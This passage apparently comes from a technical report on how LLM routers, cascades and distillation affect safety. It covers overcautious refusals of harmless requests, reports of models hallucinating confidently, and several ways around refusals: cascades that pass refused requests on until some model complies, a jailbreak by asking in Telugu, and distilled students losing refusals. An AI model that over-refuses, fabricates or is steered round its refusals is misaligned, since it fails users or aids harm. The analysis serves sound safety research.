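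SCRouter's classifier still misses about a quarter of security-related requests from new sources. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) similarly found that conclusions about safety routers change when the test holds out whole categories of harm.

The security score also combines nine dimensions, and only about 5,500 of the 38,869 requests come from the categories for harmful requests and cyber risk. The benchmark has no separate set of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, so it is a poor test of over-refusal. The SCRouter paper calls the router "a cost-aware routing layer, not a safety guarantee", and its formula sets no minimum level of security. With a high enough μ, a cheap, insecure model can win even when the classifier is certain that a request is harmful.

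Training labels are another source of error. Routers usually learn from one answer per model to each request, but another attempt might have produced a different answer. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, gave six models five rewordings of each question and collected five answers to each rewording. The model that looked best changed between samples for 97% of graduate-level science questions, and for about 65% of questions in mathematics and reading comprehension. They therefore train routers on a score that also penalizes inconsistency:

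average quality − λ · average cost − β · variability of quality

Here λ is the weight on cost and β is the weight on inconsistency. Lai and colleagues did not test refusal, but the problem would apply there too. If a model refuses a harmful request nine times in ten, it will usually look safe in a single sample. With repeated samples, its average quality on that request is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. If β is 0.5, its score before costs is 0.75, compared with 1 for a model that always refuses.

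### Conversations and agents

All the tests so far in this section used single requests or questions. Conversations are harder to route because the latest message may be unclear without the earlier ones. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who describes COVID symptoms and then asks, "what should I eat?" A router that uses only the last message misses the illness. If it uses the whole conversation, a long, unrelated passage, such as a block of code, can skew its choice. If it searches the history for similar messages, it may find nothing because the two messages share few words.

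In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, removing the earlier messages lowered a judge's rating by at least three points out of ten for 59% of the messages tested. Whether a model should refuse can also depend on earlier messages. For example, "How long before anyone notices?" is an ordinary question about a typo on a website but an alarming one about money taken from an employer.

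The router that Xue and colleagues built keeps a detailed record of recent exchanges and a running summary of the whole conversation. For each message, it calculates how much of this history to use, as a weight between 0 and 1. The weight averaged 0.78 for messages that depended on the context and 0.28 for the rest, although nobody had labelled the messages for the router. Its cost advantage over the best single-message router grew with conversation length. To match the strongest model's quality in two-turn conversations, it needed a normalized cost of 0.65, compared with 0.86 for the single-message router. In conversations of eight turns or more, it needed 0.45, compared with 0.92.

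Much of that saving comes from staying with a model that has already read the conversation. This could work against safety, because a warning sign that appears late in a conversation has to be much stronger to make the router switch models. Suppose Haiku 5.5 has handled a 50,000-token conversation and the next message is one that Opus 5.5 would refuse. At the prices given earlier, having Opus read the conversation would cost $0.20. If the operator values a correct answer at $0.50, the router would switch only if the predicted gain in the chance of a correct answer were at least 40 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the short request in the first worked example.

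Each answer also affects what the user writes next, so a router's early choices change the messages it receives later. With five models and eight turns, there are 390,625 (5^8) possible sequences of models. Xue and colleagues could not try them all, so they trained the router on ratings of answers to recorded conversations, with the earlier replies fixed. They also built an interactive test in which a simulated user responds to whichever model answers. In their main experiments, a language model rated each answer from 1 to 10, and they did not measure refusal separately.

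Agents make the problem worse because each action changes the files and data that the next step uses. Developers often evaluate routers by replaying logs. They take a recorded run by one model, insert another model's recorded output where the router would have switched, and assume the rest of the run would have stayed the same. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption on programming tasks by stopping an agent partway through, rebuilding its working environment, and letting either the same model or a different one continue.

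In Gonuguntla's experiments, switching models changed 61% to 94% of later actions. After an early switch, the next action differed about three-quarters of the time, compared with 6% when the larger model continued and 35% when the smaller one did. Over the rest of the run, the smaller model departed from its own earlier actions in more than 90% of cases, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Switching changed whether the agent solved the task in five cases, while letting the same model continue never did in 359 attempts. The models were small, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and solved at most 3% of tasks on their own, so these results are better evidence about actions than about success rates.

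A log in which the reference model stopped before deleting a customer's records does not show what a substitute would have done. The substitute might have reached that point through different steps, or never reached it. To find out, the operator has to run the substitute in an environment where a wrong deletion does no harm.

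## Cascades and the rule that accepts a cheap answer

In a cascade, the cheapest model answers first, and a scoring rule either accepts the answer or passes the request to the next model. The rule scores each answer, often between 0 and 1, and the customer receives the first answer whose score reaches a threshold. If the request reaches the last model, the cascade returns that model's answer whatever its quality.

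The cost depends mainly on how often the cascade accepts the cheap answer. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which sets its threshold with a statistical method called conformal calibration, gives the average cost per request for two models:

price of the cheap model + price of the larger model × P(deferred)

If the larger model costs 2.7 times as much as the cheap one and the cascade accepts 80% of cheap answers, the average cost per query is 1 + 2.7 × 0.2 = 1.54 times that of the cheap model, a saving of 43% over using the larger model alone. The cascade would cost more than the larger model alone if it accepted fewer than 37% (1 ÷ 2.7) of cheap answers. This formula leaves out the cost of scoring the answers, and published savings may too. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) cites a reported saving of up to 60% that does not appear to account for the cost of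 the model that scored the answers.

### FrugalGPT and a successor

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built an early cascade of commercial language models. At the time, GPT-4 cost 150 times as much per input token as GPT-J, a small model. The acceptance score came from DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any in the cascade, which they trained to predict whether an answer to a given question is correct. An optimizer then chose three of 12 models, their order and their thresholds to maximize correct answers within a budget. The paper also proposed training cheap models on an expensive model's answers, but its experiments covered only the cascade.

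One of the tasks was to read a news headline and say which way the price of gold was moving. With a budget of one-fifth of GPT-4's cost, the optimizer put GPT-J first, J1-L second and GPT-4 last. The cascade accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96 and J1-L's if it scored above 0.37. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and its accuracy was 1.5% higher. The paper's better-known figure, a saving of up to 98%, is for a different setting where the cascade only had to match the best single model.

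The cascade could beat GPT-4 because on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades more systematically, with eight models and five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. Depending on the benchmark and the acceptance score, a two-model cascade was 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never more than 0.43 points. Chen and colleagues had used three models without comparing them with the best pair.

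Bouchard explains why extra models add so little. Deferring a request helps only if the first model is wrong and the next one is right, and it does damage in the opposite case. For two models, the accuracy that a score adds over deferring the same number of requests at random, averaged over all deferral rates, is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(*A*₁ − ½) − *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)(*A*₂ − ½)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of requests that the cheap model and the larger model get right. *A*₁ is the probability that a request the cheap model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong, and *A*₂ is the same probability for requests the larger model gets right and wrong.

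Suppose the cheap model is right 70% of the time, the larger one 90%, and *A*₁ is 0.8. If the score doesn't predict whether the larger model is right, *A*₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 6.3 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects how hard the question is, *A*₂ might also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 3.6 points because the cascade sends the larger model many questions that it also gets wrong.

Deferring more items can also lower accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a cascade of hallucination detectors that starts with the most accurate one. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when that detector deferred on the 20% to 30% of items it was least sure of. For a fourth type, any deferral lowered accuracy.

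### What each score can detect

| Acceptance score | What it measures | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | How probable the model's words were, according to the model itself | None |
| Agreement | Whether several cheap answers to the same request match | One cheap answer per sample |
| A separate judge | Whether another model rates the answer as acceptable | One run of the judge |

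A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so measuring its confidence takes little extra computation. Bouchard compared five scores based on these probabilities with four that a simple statistical model learned from graded answers, and none was best on every test. One learned score used the text of the request and the answer to predict how much the next model would improve the result. It gave the largest gains on trivia, mathematics and programming, but the smallest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

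*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes checking for agreement among several cheap models or among repeated answers from one model. This can expose guessing, since an invented date will often change from one answer to the next. For the request in the first worked example, five answers from Haiku 5.5 cost $0.00225, an eighth of the price of one answer from Opus 5.5.

Only the judge can assess whether the answer suits the request. It could detect a missing warning or an unsupported claim if its instructions or training cover them.

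A confidently wrong answer can pass all three checks. Suppose a country banned a common cold medicine last month, and a customer of the travel company asks whether it is allowed in hand luggage. The cheap model learned the old rule, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 and repeats it in all five samples. A judge trained on the same outdated web pages approves the answer.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) built cascades in which a cheap judge decided the cases it was confident about and a larger language model decided the rest. On the confident cases, the larger model would mostly have repeated the cheap judge's errors, so consulting it would have caught few of them and added little accuracy.

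A harmful answer can pass just as easily. Confidence and agreement do not measure harm, so a model that reliably complies scores well on both. Judge models can also miss harm. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), models were asked how to run a deepfake advertisement featuring a brand's spokesperson without permission. Two refused in English but answered when asked in Telugu. One gave a step-by-step procedure that ended with a short note on ethics, and the judge model accepted the answer because of the note.

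### The failure rate of the whole cascade

Call an answer bad if it is wrong, fabricated or harmful, or fails in some other way that the operator cares about. In a two-model cascade, every request is either accepted or deferred, so the two kinds of failure add up:

P(bad) = P(accepted and bad) + P(deferred and the larger model's answer is bad)

Suppose the cheap model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The scoring rule accepts 720 of the correct answers and 40 of the 200 wrong ones. It defers the other 240 questions to the larger model, which gets 36 of them wrong.

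| | Questions | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 760 | 40 |
| Deferred | 240 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 76 |

The cascade fails on 76 questions, or 7.6%. Suppose the larger model would have failed on 50, or 5%, if it had answered everything. Its failure rate on the deferred questions is higher than 5%, because the scoring rule selects hard questions for deferral. An operator who applied the 5% rate to those questions would expect only 12 failures there and 52 in total, almost as few as with the larger model alone.

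If the larger model is the reference model, only the 40 accepted failures can be violations. Suppose the reference model would also have failed on 10 of them. The violation rate is then 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The cheap model also correctly answers four accepted questions that the reference model would have got wrong, so the net loss is 26 correct answers, the difference between 76 and 50.

Like the routing objectives discussed earlier, the formula gives every failure equal weight. *RADE* (2026) argues that a safety-aware router should also consider how severe a failure would be, and still be able to escalate after the cheap model has answered, for example when sources conflict.

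### When a refusal counts as a bad answer

If the cheap model refuses to help someone forge a prescription, a cascade that scores answers by confidence or agreement will probably accept the refusal, because stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" are highly probable and vary little between samples. A cascade that scores answers by predicted correctness may well reject it. In a dataset like the gold headlines, a refusal is never the right answer, so a scorer trained on such data is likely to rate refusals low.

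The cascade then passes the request to the next model, which may comply. If the scorer accepts that answer, the cascade stops, so any model can end the process by complying. A refusal is final only if it comes from the last model.

As an illustration, take three models that each refuse a certain kind of harmful request 90% of the time, independently of one another, and a scorer that rejects every refusal and accepts every other answer:

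P(at least one complies) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271

If three models each comply 10% of the time, independently of one another, the cascade complies about 27% of the time. Real models are unlikely to be independent, since a blatant request will tend to make all of them refuse. The cascade would comply 10% of the time if all three models complied with the same requests, and 30% if no two complied with the same request. In every case, such a cascade complies at least as often as its most permissive model.

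That member can be far more permissive than the rest. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) tested models on 166 prompts of the kinds that leading models typically refuse, with higher scores for fewer refusals. GPT-5 scored 11, GPT-4o scored 18, and Grok 4 scored 51.

That benchmark scores refusals as failures in 29 of its 32 categories and rewards them only in the other three, which include human trafficking and self-harm. Other scorers vary with their purpose. One judge prompt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives a complete refusal 0 and a direct answer 100, even if the answer is harmful. This is reasonable for counting refusals but would be dangerous as an acceptance score. The rubric for dangerous requests in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) instead favors a clear, brief refusal and penalizes usable harmful instructions.

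Scores based on user satisfaction would also threaten honesty. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less so with hallucinations and least with refusals. Explaining occasional refusals made people less dissatisfied with them. A scorer trained on such ratings could reject "I don't know" from one model and accept a made-up answer from the next. These examples show how easily a score can penalize refusals, but none of the scorers comes from a cascade, so they don't show how often working cascades do this.

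Some routing software can send a refused request to another model. A code example in LiteLLM's documentation does this with any response that contains "i don't think i can answer". The comment beside it describes this as a fallback for when "the model refuses to answer", but an honest model might use the same words to admit ignorance. OpenRouter can also try another model when the first refuses because of content moderation, but only if the developer has supplied a list of models to try.

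The effect of deferring a refusal depends on the order of the models. If the reference model comes last, deferring does no harm in itself, because the reference model gives the final response. Violations then come only from cheaper models that comply before the request reaches it. A fallback list usually starts with the preferred model. If that is the reference model and it rightly refuses, it is a violation for any later model to comply.

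Sending a refused request to another model can also be the right thing to do. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors for students with challenging behaviour, used Gemini to write grading criteria for 518 categories of student. Gemini's safety filter blocked one category, possibly because the description combined a young child, a disability and severe distress. The benchmark's software treated the block as a failed call and gave the task to GPT-5.5.

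A better rule would accept a refusal if the request is harmful and defer to the next model if it is harmless. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a scorer on users' reactions to chatbot answers, includes a step that could do this. A language model checks whether the chatbot refused and, if so, whether the request was dangerous. The paper reports that this identifies justified refusals effectively. In a cascade, the check would require an extra call for each suspected refusal. It would also depend on recognizing harmful requests, and SCRouter's classifier was much less reliable at this when the requests came from unfamiliar sources.

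### Database queries with a stated error limit

Some database systems use language models to read every record in a collection, for example to find the court opinions that reverse an earlier ruling. Running a large model on every record is expensive, so these systems use cascades too. Unlike most cascades, these have a limit, set in advance, on how far their results may differ from those of running the large model on every record.

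*Semantic Operators* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2024) describes LOTUS, a system that adds operations such as "keep the rows that satisfy this English sentence" to ordinary data tables. Each operation has a *gold algorithm*, an expensive reference procedure that defines its correct result. For a filter, the gold algorithm asks the large model about every row. An optimization is correct if it lowers the cost and, with a probability the user chooses, meets an accuracy target relative to the gold algorithm. This resembles a compiler's definition of faithfulness, but with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof about every case.

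LOTUS filters rows with two thresholds. It keeps rows that the small model scores high, drops rows that it scores low, and sends the rest to the large model. To set the thresholds, it runs both models on a sample of at least 100 rows. The user sets targets for precision (the share of kept rows that the large model would also keep) and recall (the share of rows the large model would keep that the filter finds). In a fact-checking test on 1,000 claims, with both targets at 90% and a 20% chance of missing them allowed, the program was 91.0% accurate, compared with 91.2% for the gold algorithm, and ran 1.7 times as fast.

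Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, offer a stronger guarantee with a method called BARGAIN:

P(share of records on which the output matches the large model's ≥ *T*) ≥ 1 − δ

With *T* = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the output for 1,000 records differs from the large model's on at most 100 of them, in at least nine runs out of ten. BARGAIN finds its threshold in four steps:

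1. Start with a high threshold on the small model's confidence.
2. Draw random records above it and run the large model on them.
3. When a statistical test shows that the two models agree on at least 90% of the records above the threshold, lower it and repeat.
4. When more sampling looks unlikely to pass the test, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The table shows the share of large-model calls that each method avoided at these settings. GPT-4o was the large model and GPT-4o mini the small one. LOTUS takes its procedure for setting thresholds from SUPG, an older method.

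| Records | SUPG | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one threshold per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 3.2% | 41.8% | 36.7% |
| Court opinions | 24.4% | 48.0% | 58.6% |
| Film scripts | 1.5% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 4.4% | 48.1% | 42.9% |

BARGAIN's savings are modest compared with FrugalGPT's 80%, and on film scripts they are almost zero. When the small model's confidence poorly predicts whether it agrees with the large one, BARGAIN meets its guarantee by using the large model.

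SUPG's guarantee relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows. Zeighami and colleagues altered image data to expose this weakness, and SUPG missed its target on that data more than 75% of the time, although the setting allowed 10%. The problem seems milder on ordinary data. Patel and colleagues ran their filter 50 times with a very weak small model, and it missed its targets less often than the settings allowed.

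Agreement of at least *T* also means a violation rate of at most 1 − *T*, because every violation is a disagreement. In a database, all the records are available at the start, so the sample comes from exactly the data that the guarantee covers, whereas a chat service cannot sample future requests.

The guarantee covers only agreement with the large model, which may be wrong. If the large model is right on 95% of records and the output matches it on 90%, the output could be right on as few as 85%. The reference procedure, called the gold algorithm, may also require too many model calls to run for comparison. For one medical task, it would have needed about 6.1 million calls, which Patel and colleagues estimated would take 25 days. The optimized version needed about 5,300 calls and 35 minutes, but nobody could compare its complete output with the gold algorithm's.

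A cascade can also meet an accuracy target while getting rare cases wrong. In one of BARGAIN's datasets, only 2% of records are positive, so a program that always answered "no" would agree with the reference on 98% of them. Users can set a recall target instead, but Zeighami and colleagues prove that when positives are very rare, a broad class of methods cannot guarantee recall without letting in many false positives. BARGAIN therefore lets users weaken the guarantee so that it ignores positives in regions where positives are sparse. An operator who wants to guarantee that a cascade preserves rare refusals faces a similar difficulty.

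BARGAIN handles only tasks with a fixed set of labels and leaves open-ended answers to future work. The game-review dataset has 855 reviews instead of the intended 1,000 because many did not pass OpenAI's toxicity filter, so the measured agreement does not cover the reviews that a model was most likely to refuse.

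## What distillation carries over and what it loses

A distilled model has no better model to pass its doubtful answers to, so any errors caused by gaps in its training reach the customer.

### What the student learns to match

For any request *x*, a model gives each possible reply *y* a probability. Let *p* be the teacher's probabilities and *q* the student's. The usual measure of the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

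KL(*x*) = the average of log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *q*(*y*|*x*) over the replies *y* that the teacher gives to *x*

It is zero when the two models give every reply with the same probability, and it grows when the student gives low probability to replies the teacher often gives. Training adjusts the student to minimize one number:

distillation loss = the average of KL(*x*) over the requests *x* in the training set

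*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss half the weight and the other half to matching the reference answers in the dataset. A company that uses the teacher through an API often can't see *p*, so it collects the teacher's replies and trains the student to make them more probable. With enough replies, this minimizes the same loss, because log *p* does not depend on the student.

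Take the request for help forging a prescription, and again suppose that the only possible replies are "Sorry" and "Sure". The teacher refuses 99.9% of the time and the student 90%. The divergence is

0.999 × log(0.999/0.9) + 0.001 × log(0.001/0.1) ≈ 0.10

If one training request in 10,000 is of this kind, the gap adds 0.00001 to the loss. If none is, the student could output "Sure" for every such request without raising the loss.

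In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the replies and the teacher supplies its probabilities for them. Developers often combine this with the reverse divergence, which averages log *q* − log *p* over the student's replies. In the example, the reverse divergence is 0.37, almost four times as large, because it heavily penalizes a reply that the teacher would almost never give. But it is also an average over the requests in the training set.

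### Why students learn rare cases worst

Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*, analyse how the remaining difference depends on the amount of data. They did not train a smaller student. They trained a small module that replaces a common phrase of two to four tokens with a single artificial token, so that an unchanged model has less to read, and they used a distillation loss to keep the model's predictions the same. For a phrase that occurs in *N* training contexts, they prove that with high probability

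expected divergence in new contexts ≤ average divergence in the training contexts + *K*/√*N*

The constant *K* depends on the module's flexibility, the largest possible divergence and the number of candidate phrases. The proof uses a standard bound on how much an average over *N* samples can differ from the true average, adjusted because the module was fitted to those same samples.

The first term is the error that remains on the training data, and more data may never remove it. The second shrinks slowly, because halving it takes four times as many contexts. The travel company's 200,000 training answers might include 20,000 about check-in times and 20 refusals of harmful requests. If the same relation holds for kinds of request, the second term would be about 32 times as large for the refusals as for the check-in answers, since there are 1,000 times as many check-in answers and the square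 root of 1,000 is about 32.

That is an extrapolation. The theorem also assumes that contexts are independent and that new ones come from the same distribution as the old. Attackers who look for unusual wording deliberately break the second assumption.

A small student may also be unable to match the teacher even on its training data. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens. As the number of contexts grows, a student of fixed size can represent a smaller fraction of them exactly, and its probabilities become closer to uniform. If the same thing happens with refusals, the student will refuse less consistently than its teacher.

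*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested a rare behaviour by training teachers to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the request, which they did almost perfectly. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' probabilities inherited substantially more in some settings. Probabilities carry more information than a sample because they show when the teacher came close to refusing but did not.

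### The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) with 671 billion parameters. It also released six much smaller student models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared each student with the original model before distillation, using two tests. One consists of multiple-choice questions about which content is risky, and the other of risky questions that a model should decline.

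| Starting model | Risky content identified, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

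After distillation, four of the six students were worse at identifying risky content, but four also gave fewer harmful answers. The other two gave more, and both had started from models that gave none. The researchers describe an overall decline in safety, but distillation seems to have moved the students towards a common level, so that weak ones improved and strong ones got worse.

None of these figures compares a student with R1, and R1 would be a poor standard. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite a test by Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed on all 50 harmful prompts taken from the public HarmBench collection. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 gave harmful responses to 58.8% of misinformation requests, its worst category. A student that copied R1 exactly would satisfy case-by-case refinement but still be unsafe.

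*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models of the same size, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score on harmful requests (HADES) | 80% | 20% |
| Refuses to judge a harmless ethics question | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Declines questions about events after its training | 24.5% | 8.2% |
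| Discloses personal data when shown examples of doing so | 96.5% | 49.7% |

The first two rows show opposite failures of refusal. The last row shows a clear improvement. Kini and colleagues tested three kinds of reasoning model, and the distilled models protected personal data best.

To measure how far models had drifted, Kini and colleagues compared DeepSeek's smallest student with the general version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but DeepSeek had started from the mathematics version. Some of the difference they measured may have existed before the distillation.

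Imitation may also produce a shallow kind of refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed gradually. The paper suggests that a student trained to imitate reasoning may reproduce the form of deliberation without all of its function. This comparison covers only two models, which differ in more than their training.

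### Losing refusals the student already had

Many student models already refuse harmful requests before distillation because their developers trained them to. Budathoki and colleagues tested whether this behavior persists when the distillation data are harmless. They distilled a larger model into a smaller one from the same family using 15,000 ordinary instructions, then measured how often the student complied with harmful requests.

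They also varied the training format. The *chat format* uses special markers to separate the user's words from the model's, as in a deployed chatbot. The plain format has the same text without markers. All students used the chat format in testing. For each student, the table gives the test on which compliance rose most.

| Student | Test | Before | After, chat format | After, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
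| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

With the chat format, compliance rose by only two to six points on AdvBench, whose prompts the router tests also used. The Llama student's usefulness score rose from 19.8 to 29.0 over the same training, so an operator who looked only at usefulness would have seen a clear success.

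The loss function did not prevent this because the data contained no harmful requests. Training therefore did not reward refusing them, but every adjustment to the student's weights could change how it handled them. Reversing the divergence did not remove the effect. The effect is also not unique to distillation. Conventional training on the same data raised the Llama student's compliance on HarmBench to 22.5% and left the Gemma student slightly worse on SORRY-Bench than distillation did.

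Budathoki and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. In Gemma, chat-format distillation cut this distance from 369 to 176, while the plain format left it at 356. The chat-format student had become less able to tell the two kinds of request apart, so more than its wording had changed. They suggest distilling in the plain format and deploying in the chat format, but Llama lost much of its safety either way.

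Distilling refusals can also backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) succeeded more often against three students after they were trained on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. The teacher had failed on only 3.1% of the test, and the researchers think distillation amplified its small weaknesses. Changing the training data reversed the damage for two of the three students.

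### Restoring refusals with added data

Zhang, Lei and colleagues then trained DeepSeek's R1 and its six students on about 50,000 further examples to make them safer. The examples mixed safety instructions with worked reasoning so that the models would keep their reasoning ability. Identification of risky content improved by 10.7 percentage points and refusals of risky questions rose by 18.4 points, with no significant loss on tests of mathematics, science and programming. So the students had the capacity to refuse, but the original 800,000 examples had not trained them to use it.

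Other ways of restoring safety do more harm to a model's reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a distilled R1 model became 25.3% safer after training on safety data written by Qwen3-8B, but its reasoning got noticeably worse. Reasoning also declined whenever the safety data came from a different family of models.

Safety repairs can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-training methods on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. With either method, the model refused every harmful request stated directly in a document. But on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, its refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other. The repaired models were still less reliable when they had to piece a harmful request together from fragments. They had apparently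 learned to react to how a request looks, which would explain both kinds of error.

Needless refusals are easy to mistake for success. In *RealSafe-R1* (2025), a retrained 32-billion-parameter student refuses the question "What are ways of executing a person?" The original student had answered with a list of historical and current methods of capital punishment. The paper counts the refusal as an improvement, although the same information is in any encyclopedia.

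Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) also found that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team in December 2026, still judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". An operator who repairs a student with examples modelled on a benchmark should therefore expect the benchmark score to overstate how well the repair worked.

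### Facts and admissions of ignorance

Distillation transfers skills more readily than facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested the two separately with synthetic data, training students on 20,000 prompts for three rounds. Students that learned a procedure went from almost no correct answers to more than 95% in all four models tested. Students whose teacher knew additional facts never got above about 30%. Most of the remaining difference between teacher and student was at the points where an answer depended on a fact withheld from the student. The teacher put high probability on the correct digits there, while the student spread its probability over several candidates.

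In the earlier railway station example, the student would spread its probability over 1964, 1971 and other years, and it would have to write one of them. The spread could serve as a warning if the operator's software checked it, but the customer sees only a date, stated confidently.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) tested models on short factual questions and found that reasoning models distilled only by imitation, including DeepSeek's, hallucinated more than comparable models without reasoning. Models that also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and the trainer rewards good ones, tended to hallucinate less. The researchers suggest that imitation teaches the format of long reasoning but not the habit of searching memory, checking and trying again. Kini and colleagues' finding that the share of questions declined fell from 24.5% to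 8.2% is consistent with this explanation.

Training aimed at abstention does much better. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) used a strong and a weak teacher together and tested students on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. The students correctly abstained on 71.6% (Qwen3) and 73.0% (Llama) of the unanswerable questions, more often than the strong teacher did, so a student can exceed its teacher in this part of honesty. The task is easier than the railway question, though, because the student can check the passage instead of judging what it remembers.

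*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) suggests that some models already detect when a question lacks necessary information but answer anyway. When asked for the cost of a phone call without being given the opening rate, reasoning models often give a figure even though their reasoning includes a statement that the rate is missing. After self-distillation, in which the same model is teacher and student, on a single unlabelled example, the model answered despite such warnings almost ten times less often and still refused harmful requests.

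### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far the danger has been that a student fails to pick something up. Students can also acquire traits that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
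3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically for the case where the two models start from the same weights. Training such a student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject moves its weights in roughly the direction the teacher's weights had moved, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Another proposed explanation is that a model's probabilities are entangled, so making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and vice versa.

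Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues called it an artifact of *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a training method that saves compute by restricting changes to a model's weights to a small number of directions. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights without that restriction. The effect also depended on context. A student trained to prefer wolves mentioned a wolf in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them.

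Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that part of this pattern came from using the same training settings throughout. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each case. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the most restricted student then chose cats 87% of the time and the unrestricted one 3%. Unrestricted students also acquired the preference when given far more data. Other methods of keeping a student close to its original weights strengthened the effect too, which is a problem because developers use these methods to prevent side effects.

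The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Models of different sizes cannot share starting weights, so a company that distils a large model into a smaller one will usually get the weaker effect. On-policy distillation may be an exception, because Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage there for pairs that shared a model.

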